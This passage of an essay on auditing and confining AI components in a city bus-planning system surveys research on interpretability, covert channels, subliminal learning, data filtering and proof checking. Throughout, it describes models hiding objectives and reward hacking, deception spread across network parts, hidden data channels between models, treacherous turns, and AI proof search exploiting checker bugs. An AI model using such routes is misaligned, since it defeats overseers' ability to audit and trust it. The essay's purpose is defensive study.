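| Use the model's basic structure | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes sixteen times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker, even though the models are unchanged.

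The guarantee falls because no explanation accounts for everything in the network. The unexplained part looks like noise, but a proof has to cover the case where it does as much damage as possible. Suppose 100 unexplained contributions can each shift the result by 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically around 0.1 × √100 = 1. In the worst case they all point the same way, and the shift is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and it gets worse as a network gains more parts.

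*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work using the same method. It treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation yields a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. This could help auditors compare competing accounts of what a translator is doing.

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on a proof that covers everything their kernel can do, and no comparable proof exists for any model that can hold a conversation. Even if such a proof became possible, the method of Gross and colleagues requires a score for each output, and the fairness of an explanation is harder to score than an answer to which of four numbers is largest.

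### Reading a network without proving anything

Auditors could try to identify the concepts the translator is using, without trying to prove anything about it. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to stand in for part of the model. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activity in a layer as a short list of active features. Each feature gets a label based on the texts that activate it, and auditors read the labels.

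Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these readings are. In their example, an auditor reads features about cultivating a pathogen and blocks a request. After someone replaces words in the request with synonyms, the auditor reads features about workplace culture and allows the request.

They measured such changes in five families of small models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a sentence was altered. If the two lists share *k* features, their overlap is *k* / (40 − *k*). In the least stable layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, changing one word could reduce the overlap to 0.27, so only 8 or 9 of the original features remained in the top 20. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 remained. For Gemma 2, a newer model with 2 billion parameters, about 15 remained after a one-word change and about 10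 after a rephrasing.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the underlying model's next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases, so its features should have changed in those cases too. To separate the two effects, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove limits on how far the stand-in could depart from the layer it represents. Retraining the stand-in for one GPT-2 layer reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording. They worked on one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a full language model.

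Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features influence one another between an individual prompt and the model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The graphs describe a modified version of the model, with substitutes for some of the original computation, so the problem that Ladner and Althoff measured also applies to them.

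Developers could also train models from the start to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. They could then isolate small, understandable circuits for simple tasks. Keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

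Inspecting a network's internals can still help auditors who do not need certainty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score AI answers and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model. Three found the hidden objective, using feature analysis, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only converse with the model. The experiment used one model with a planted objective, so its result is not a general success rate. But a city that rents its translator from a company, and can only converse with it, has the same limited access as the team that failed.

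### Why clearing each part does not clear the whole

Engineers audit a large program by dividing it into parts and checking each one, along with the connections between them. The ARC researcher explains why this is risky for a neural network. Deception, like other thinking, lies in how the parts interact, and a single neuron can't be deceptive. An auditor who examined the neurons one by one might therefore find nothing wrong and declare a deceptive model honest.

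A small example shows how completely it can fail. Let *s* be 1 if the translator is about to leave out an awkward figure and 0 if it is not. Suppose one part of the network holds a random bit *r*, and another holds *r* ⊕ *s*, which equals *r* when *s* is 0 and the opposite of *r* when *s* is 1. Each part, examined alone, is 1 half the time whatever the translator intends. In terms of mutual information,

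I(*r*; *s*) = 0 and I(*r* ⊕ *s*; *s*) = 0,

but anyone who sees both bits can work out *s* exactly. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to examine and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides information this neatly, but the example rules out treating a list of harmless parts as proof of a harmless whole.

The researcher therefore wants to divide a model into pieces that are simple and independent of one another, so that they can't combine to produce a bad outcome. The translator and the solver raise the same concern. A translator that accepts confident technical claims might pass its audit, and so might a solver that overstates its confidence, but together they would mislead the officials.

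Inspecting a network's finished weights may also reveal nothing about how it works. According to the ARC account, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, inspecting them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms, then use these records to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. This would give auditors another reason to examine the translator's training pipeline, which is already part of the trusted computing base.

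The plan is at an early stage. ARC can estimate the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs with less computation than sampling requires, but this holds on average over networks with random weights. The researcher says ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning a trained network's structure into better estimates.

### Whether this standard is too high

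Conventional trusted bases such as seL4 also rest on unproven hardware, so it is inconsistent to demand certainty from a translator and accept less from a kernel. The two still aren't comparable, because a processor has a published description of what each instruction should do, which lets engineers recognize faults, and the translator has no such description. The translator also runs on the same kind of hardware, so its uncertainties add to the kernel's.

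Engineers in other fields also accept statistical evidence, and a city might reasonably do the same. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a translator misleads people less than once in 5,800 explanations would take about 17,500 trials without a failure. This is expensive but possible, and it would give useful evidence about ordinary mistakes.

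The calculation assumes that testers recognize every failure. If they missed half of the misleading explanations, they would need twice as many trials, and people in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing their partner's inaccurate claims. The calculation also assumes that the translator will face the same kinds of request in use as in testing. The ARC researcher is willing to learn about the world from samples, such as how often people ask for help with homework, because nothing has optimized the world to fool him, but he is not willing to learn about a model this way, because training may have optimized it to fool him. Statistical testing can therefore support a claim about accidental failures, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who searches for failures or a translator that behaves differently when it detects a test.

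The most promising reply is that a translator for a narrow purpose may be easier to understand than a general model. Verifiers' strong results in the competition on aircraft networks with five inputs and a clear task give this some support. A designer could restrict the bus translator to a fixed set of questions about routes, costs and travel times, and train it so that most of its weights are zero, which would make its circuits easier to follow. Its mathematical output could then become quite predictable.

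Its conversations would remain harder to audit, because it would still have to track what each official believes. The sentence about 750,000 minutes is only about bus routes, but whether it misleads an official depends on what he already knows.

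## Whether the solver can be kept ignorant of people

Auditing the solver looks easier than auditing the translator, because inspectors only have to confirm that the solver is ignorant of people. But designers first need a way to make it ignorant, and inspectors need a way to check that it is.

Memory protection can stop one program from reading another's password because the password sits at particular addresses, which the processor can block. Facts about people aren't confined to particular places in a solver's training data. If trips into the hospital district jump every evening at half past six, the solver can infer when the night shift starts, even if nobody wrote it down. Training rewards this inference because shift times help the solver plan better routes.

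### How information about people reaches the solver

The most obvious way for a solver to learn about people is through text. It may need to learn mathematics and programming, and people wrote most of the material it could learn from. Programmers write comments to explain what they expect colleagues to misunderstand. Mathematicians skip the steps they think readers will find obvious, and textbooks end with the exercises students find hardest. A model that learns to predict this material improves its predictions by learning what people know and what mistakes they make.

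Removing the prose would help only partly. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, especially if the designers meant them to represent human problems. The city's formal problem doesn't mention officials, but the weight of 1.5 shows that they would give up some total time savings to help the outlying district.

The weights would be more useful than the passenger data to a solver trying to mislead the officials, because the weights describe the officials and the passenger data mostly describe passengers. Each time the officials reject a network, the translator revises the problem, and a solver that remembers earlier versions can compare them. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, but 30 verdicts could distinguish up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets of preferences.

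The solver could also learn about people if developers trained it on the translator's outputs, such as thousands of formal problems. The translator has a detailed model of people, and its outputs may carry traces of that model that no reader would notice.

### Covert channels

Security engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The customer can prevent the program from reading anything else, but it is harder to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this harder task the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

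- **Storage.** The service writes the data somewhere its owner can look. It doesn't even need permission to write to a shared file. If the system lets only one program open a file at a time, the service can send a 1 by holding the file open and a 0 by closing it, and the owner's program reads each bit by trying to open the file.
- **Legitimate channels.** The service has to send its owner certain information, such as a copy of the customer's bill, and it can encode data in the amount.
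- **Covert channels.** These are not meant to carry information at all. For example, the service can vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

A correct kernel doesn't prevent leaks through covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes these channels as typically a side effect of software in the trusted computing base working properly.

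In the bus-planning system, the translator is like Lampson's service, because it has information that should not get out, and the solver is the recipient. The formal problem is a legitimate channel that can carry a lot of extra information. The translator could list 200 districts in 200! orders, so the order alone can carry log₂ 200!, or about 1,245 bits. If the last digit of each of the 19,900 weights doesn't affect which network is best, those digits can carry another 19,900 × log₂ 10, or about 66,000 bits. The time when the translator sends the problem is a covert channel.

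Lampson's most complete remedy, total isolation, forbids the confined program from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, and it doesn't fit here because the translator has to send the solver something. His alternative, masking, lets the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The mediator could do part of this by numbering the districts in a fixed order, rounding the weights and sending problems only at set times. Where full enforcement would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry and accepting a small leak.

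Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. The same rule would stop the solver from comparing successive versions of the city's problem.

These measures remove choices the translator doesn't need to make, but they can't remove the weight of 1.5, because without it the solver would solve the wrong problem. Lampson was also concerned with a service that deliberately leaks information to an owner who knows the encoding, whereas a learning system can pick up patterns that nobody meant to send.

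### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
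3. They trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favorite animal was.

The student often named the teacher's favorite animal. In one comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats chose cats 87 percent of the time. Another student, trained on the same lists by a different method, chose cats only 3 percent of the time.

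The first student was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, while the second had all its weights adjusted. The addition's rank sets how many directions it can change the model in. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. The effect also depended on context. After one training run, a student chose wolves 50 percent of the time when given the same background instructions as in training, but only 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

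Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but it took far more data. Penalizing large changes to the model could strengthen the effect without lowering the rank. These results make it unlikely that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. They also mean that a developer can't rely on keeping changes small to block hidden influence.

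The effect also occurs outside lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new training tasks, although in one, summarization, a preference for whales transferred almost every time but a preference for giraffes never did. According to the paper, the method it presents can detect and prevent such transfer without harming task performance.

Even the choice of examples can carry a preference. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with an existing collection of prompts *p*, each with a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻. They score each pair by how much an instruction *s*, such as "you love owls", increases a model's tendency to favor *r*⁺:

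*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)].

A student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs. The student can acquire the preference even though the teacher writes nothing. A translator could therefore influence the solver just by selecting its training problems, without writing any.

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same base model, and this is its main limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. Qwen students trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. None of the other five combinations showed clear transfer either. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

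In a related effect called phantom transfer, a preference does pass between different models. A teacher model with a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and researchers delete every answer that seems to refer to the preferred thing. Later work cited by Feng and colleagues found that the remaining answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which human readers could often identify. Phantom transfer may therefore result from imperfect filtering.

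These experiments mostly transferred preferences, and the students' earlier training had already covered cats and wolves. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites studies in which harmful tendencies also transferred. None of this shows that lists of numbers could convey psychology to a solver with no knowledge of people. But the results suggest that designers should not build the solver and the translator from the same base model. A solver that started as a copy of the translator's language model would also contain a great deal of knowledge about people even without such transfer.

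### Filtering the training data

Designers could try to remove information about people from the data before training. In the best-documented test of this approach, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured what the models had learned with questions on related but harmless topics.

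1. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted topics.
2. They searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labeled, read the rest and decided which to remove. In a stricter version, the researchers removed all of them without using the classifier.
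4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that did not offer a list of answers to compare. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of the unwanted material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received other protections after training.

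The protection failed when the researchers supplied the information along with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A human-blind solver would have the same weakness, because every real bus problem would include information about commuters even if the solver's training data did not.

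Human modeling would be harder to filter out for other reasons too. Names of pathogens are rare enough that a word search can clear most documents as safe, but almost every document on the internet is by people, about people or both. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. In earlier work, other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. Knowing how people react to a long table seems closer to a general tendency than to a fact about a virus, because a model could learn it from almost any conversation. If so, designers would have to choose a small set of safe data instead of deleting the dangerous part of a large one.

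### Steering knowledge into a part that can be removed

Filters miss things, so researchers have also tried to control where a network stores the unwanted knowledge. During training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter so that the network does better on that example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these adjustments so that chosen examples changed only a chosen part of the network. They could then delete that part.

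One of their experiments used a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to train only the other 16. Withholding examples would not have achieved this separation, because they found that when a network of this kind learned from only half of the digits, its code still contained enough information to reconstruct the others accurately. A solver might similarly learn general patterns from data that do not concern people and then apply them to people.

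The researchers also found an effect they call absorption, in which knowledge related to the labeled examples moves to the same place in the model. They trained a language model so that the word "California" adjusted one number in its internal state. Afterward, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the words most associated with that number, although nobody had labeled them. This is promising for isolating human modeling, because nobody could label every sentence that reveals something about people.

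In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They tested it by trying to remove knowledge of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish.

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish, including 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When a story was labeled as Spanish, they let it adjust only the reserved part.
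3. When a story was labeled as English, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. They trained on unlabeled stories in the usual way.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

To measure leakage, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. With an ordinary filter it would be 100 percent, because a model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

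In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model that they trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much further training, half of it on biology, it took to restore that knowledge.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
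| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking resisted recovery as well as the strictest filter did, and it kept more of what the model had learned from the related subjects. It needed 5 or 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because their models are far smaller than leading ones. They also expect masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied with the question.

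None of these experiments targeted human modeling. Cloud and colleagues mention that such methods might one day control the capacity for deception, but they worked with digits, words, children's stories and a simple game. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, which Shilov and colleagues think is already a larger share than a realistic target would have. Information about people would make up a much larger share, so it might need a large part of the network, and the rest might be unable to do useful work.

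The method also produces two models from one training run, the complete one and one with a part deleted. Using the complete model as the translator and the other as the solver would save money, but developers might restore some of what they had deleted if they later trained the solver on the translator's outputs. The two models would share almost all their weights, and subliminal learning works best under a similar condition.

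### Training without human data

A solver that never learned from people would have less to forget. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave the example of a Go program, which doesn't need to model humans. It can learn by playing against itself, because the rules determine who wins. He thought similar methods might work for parts of mathematics and physics. Donald Hobson, an audience member, noted that a computer with unlimited time could solve such problems by trying every possibility, since a fixed rule can score each answer.

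Bus planning can partly meet this condition. Developers could generate millions of artificial cities with random streets, budgets and trips, and have software score each network by total travel time. The solver would receive no data about real passengers in training. It would receive such data only when the translator sent it the city's problem. The mediator could limit the detail in that problem, for example by giving trips per day instead of trips per half hour, but this would make the timetable worse for the night shift.

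Shah doubted that this approach would extend to scientific reasoning in general. He agreed that it can work in some fields and mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But he thought it would be much harder for a system to discover general reasoning through something like evolution than to learn it from humans.

Self-play also doesn't guarantee a harmless solver. A program that competes against copies of itself may learn to predict and exploit opponents. Another member of the audience asked whether an AI that reasons about agents in general might attack whoever is running it, even without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about humans, but still frightening. Shah thought designers who take this approach should probably exclude both kinds of reasoning, which would rule out some kinds of self-play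 training.

### Measuring what the solver knows

Garrabrant suggested that inspectors could realistically hope to determine whether there is mutual information between the model and humans. For an ignorant solver, the mutual information I(*K*; *H*) between its internal state *K* and some set of facts about people *H* should be near zero.

Hobson objected that this standard is too strict, because many facts about the world are also evidence about people. Suppose a solver has learned only which hours are dark, which is a fact about astronomy. If half of all hours are dark, and darkness correctly indicates whether most people are asleep in 90 percent of hours, the solver has about 0.53 bits of information per hour about sleep. Hobson proposed measuring the information that remains once background facts *B* are known, or I(*K*; *H* | *B*). If *B* includes the hours of darkness, the result is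 zero, as it should be.

This correction creates a new problem if the background facts include the city's travel data and the solver learned everything it knows from those data. *K* then adds no information to *B*, so I(*K*; *H* | *B*) is zero even if the solver has used the data to work out a detailed psychology of commuters. Mutual information counts a conclusion as known once the evidence for it is known, however much reasoning it takes to reach. Garrabrant replied that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual measure. He thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody has defined yet.

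In practice, inspectors would have to rely on narrower tests, such as probes, which are small programs trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Cloud and colleagues ran a similar test on their compressed digits, training separate programs, which they called certificates, to reconstruct every digit from one half of the code. The certificate for the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is fairly good evidence that the second half lacked the information needed to reconstruct 0 to 4, because the same certificate succeeded where information was present.

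A probe that finds nothing shows only that this probe could not find the fact in the activity it examined. A more complex probe might find it, or the information might be spread across the network so that no single part reveals it. The solver might also lack the fact now but infer it later from a new problem. A positive result can mislead too, since a probe that predicts sleep might only be detecting darkness.

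Retraining can also provide evidence of what a model still knows. The biology model that had gone through unlearning recovered with about a seventh as much data as the strictly filtered one, which suggests that unlearning had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it. Inspectors could train both a copy of the solver and a solver that had seen only artificial cities on transcripts of council meetings, then measure how quickly each learned to predict which flaws officials overlook. If the copy learned much faster, the original solver probably already knew something about people.

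Inspectors would also need good questions. On the standard biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A test of knowledge about people could make an ignorant solver look knowledgeable in the same way. It could also miss knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since a better attack might get more out of it.

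### What a very capable solver would learn anyway

Shah accepted most of the case for a human-blind system that is only somewhat more capable than people. Such a system probably couldn't carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it can act against people successfully, because doing so requires a model of them. But he objected that this protection would not last as systems became more capable. A solver with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. A sufficiently capable solver could do this very quickly. At that level of capability, Shah found a system without human models more frightening than one trained with human feedback, because he could at least hope that the feedback had taught the latter to try to help.

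Garrabrant replied that he wanted to use systems that know nothing about people only for a limited period, to develop technology that would make a safer approach possible. At some point, he argued, people have to get human values into the future, and such systems can't do that for them. His example of a safer approach was a scheme in which a very large number of simulated people answer hard questions by dividing them up among themselves. He thought this would be much safer than training an AI to imitate the process, and that only a lack of computing power and technology prevents it. He offered the example as a proof of concept, not a plan he would want to carry out.

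Shah was willing to postpone the problem this way but doubted the approach would work. Joe Collman, also in the audience, pointed out that a powerful technology might put someone in charge without making later AI systems safer. Garrabrant's reply therefore depends on finding a technology that does make them safer, and that a human-blind system can develop before it becomes capable enough to learn about people by itself.

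A bus planner doesn't need to be nearly that capable. Designers can also make Shah's scenario less likely by limiting the solver's authority. If it has no network connection and the operating system restores it to its original state after each problem, it can't look for information about people elsewhere or learn about the officials from one problem to the next. It can still draw conclusions from each problem, and a more capable solver will draw more of them from the same data. Evidence that one version of the solver is ignorant of people therefore doesn't show that its successor is, even if the city sends both the same problem.

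## Checking what the translator produces instead of trusting it

A check on a model's output can remain useful after evidence about what the model knows is out of date, because the check works the same way whichever model produced the output. This is the main advantage of leaving the translator outside the trusted computing base and relying on a mediator. Mathematicians already check the proofs that their programs write instead of trusting the programs.

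### Why nobody has to trust a prover

Lean is a proof assistant, like Isabelle, which the seL4 team used to check its proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes how Lean handles a proof.

1. A person or an AI writes a script of commands called tactics, which outline the argument.
2. Lean turns the script into a proof term, a derivation that spells out every step.
3. A small program called the kernel checks the proof term against the rules of the logic. It never sees the tactics.

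Lean also contains much other software, including automation that searches for proofs, and any of it may have bugs. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. For this reason, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) calls the kernel the "trusted computing base". According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of C++, which makes it smaller than seL4. It can be this small because it only has to check proofs, which is routine even for proofs that can take years of ingenuity to find.

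A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if people can check its proofs with a small program that they can inspect independently. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching page, describes the aim as concentrating trust, not abolishing it. This small program, the kernel, lets people accept proofs from an AI that they don't trust at all. In the project that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes, no person reviewed any of the proofs, and trust rested on the kernel and the statements it checked. The kernel couldn't cover two links between the hardware design and the finished circuit. These needed other checking tools because nobody had published a general way to bring such designs into Lean.

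Kernels have bugs too. The worst are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024) calls these bugs rare and says they tend to occur where the developers never thought to test. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes the Lean developers, describes one that came to light in July 2026. Someone had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it only because of a mistake in how it handled one kind of definition. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. An AI that searches hard for a proof can therefore find a flaw in the checker instead.

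Running several independent kernels reduces this risk, since a false proof then passes only if every kernel has a bug that lets it through. Lean (2026), a set of slides from the project, lists four kernels in three programming languages.

Some proofs use compiled code for long calculations. This convenience enlarges the trusted base again because, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) warns, people must then trust the compiler too. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists everything its proof relies on: the kernel, certain axioms (two of them results from earlier papers), the compiler and interpreter that run 25 calculation programs, and the formal statement of the main theorem. The list omits data from outside Lean, such as factorizations, because the proof checks them.

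Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the statement the person wrote. The manual lists human error in that statement as a remaining risk.

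### One theorem, from English to a checked proof

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how such an error can arise, using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded. A faithful formal version takes a nonempty compact set *K* and a function *f* that is continuous on *K*, and concludes that

∃*x* ∈ *K* ∀*y* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

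In words, *K* contains a point *x* where *f* is at least as large as it is at every point *y* in *K*. A prover writes tactics for this statement, Lean builds the proof term, and the kernel accepts it. After that, nobody needs to know how the prover found the proof.

Suppose the translation leaves out the word "nonempty". The empty set is compact but contains no point where *f* could reach a maximum, so the statement is now false. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, and the prover's repeated failures may lead someone to notice the mistake.

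A translation that reverses the order of the quantifiers is harder to catch:

∀*y* ∈ *K* ∃*x* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

This requires only that for each *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*), and *x* = *y* always works. The kernel accepts a very short, correct proof of a worthless theorem.

The same mistake could happen in the bus planner. The mediator needs a proof that the solver's network saves at least as much weighted time as every other affordable network. If the translator reverses the quantifiers, the proof only has to show that for every affordable network, some affordable network saves at least as much. That is true in any city, so the solver could return the worst network with a valid proof.

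The kernel therefore removes the prover from the trusted base but leaves the translation in it. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) states that the kernel checks proofs, not statements. An AI assistant helped write the paper's Lean code, but the authors themselves compared the formal statements with the original results.

### How often translations are unfaithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems mistranslate mathematics. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and asked each system to write them in Lean without proving them. A Lean statement that compiles is well formed but may still mean something different from the English. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore graded how well each compiled statement matched the original. The researchers accepted a translation only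 if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Translation errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

People reviewed all 67 of the agent's rejected translations and confirmed that 54 had real errors, so almost a quarter of its 227 translations compiled but had the wrong meaning. Access to the compiler's error messages contributed to this. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 only those messages, accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, but translations that compiled and failed the grading rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises its code until it compiles may get it to compile by changing its meaning.

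The two newest models did far better, though their figures are less certain. Only GPT-5.2 judged their translations, and two language models, rather than people, checked its rejections for errors. One of those reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, which was checking its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the true error rates are unknown. The textbooks are public, and both models may have seen them in training.

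Some errors are hard to see even for people who read the formal statement. One textbook exercise states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's translation looks right but is false, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

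As translators improve, the judges' alarms become less useful. Let *e* be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, *f* the chance that a judge rejects a faithful one, and *m* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Suppose *f* and *m* are both 10 percent. If 30 percent of translations are wrong, 79 percent of rejections are real errors, but if only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent. In the second case, an official would receive about eleven false alarms for every real error and might stop reading the alarms.

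### Ways to check a translation

People can read the formal statement, as the Lean manual advises. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) argues that formal proofs should be legible too, because skeptical readers want assurance that doesn't depend on a computer. He adds that a legible proof can reveal an incorrect definition.

Software can also look for warning signs. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines several checks, including a search for counterexamples to the statement. That search could catch the version of the maximum theorem without "nonempty", since the empty set is a counterexample. It would miss the version with reversed quantifiers, because that one is true.

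Another option is to translate the request several times and have a prover try to derive each version from the others. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations this way and proved 62 percent equivalent. The prover could not decide the rest in its limited search time. However, if two models misinterpret the request in the same way, their translations will be equivalent but wrong.

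Most automatic measurements of whether a translation is faithful rely on model judges. *Sage* (2026) requires four unanimous verdicts from a judge model, because a compiler can't detect a missing condition or an answer slipped into the statement. This puts a language model back in the trusted computing base for the policy that the translation is faithful.

Mathematics is also an easy case. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that compares 460 statements with their translations phrase by phrase, and finds that even in mathematics, a statement takes much of its meaning from the surrounding text and unwritten conventions. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier measures of faithfulness didn't test whether definitions match. Definitions are the main difficulty in the city's request, because people who "struggle to get to work"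 has no textbook definition, unlike a mathematical term such as "compact".

### CaMeL and untrusted documents

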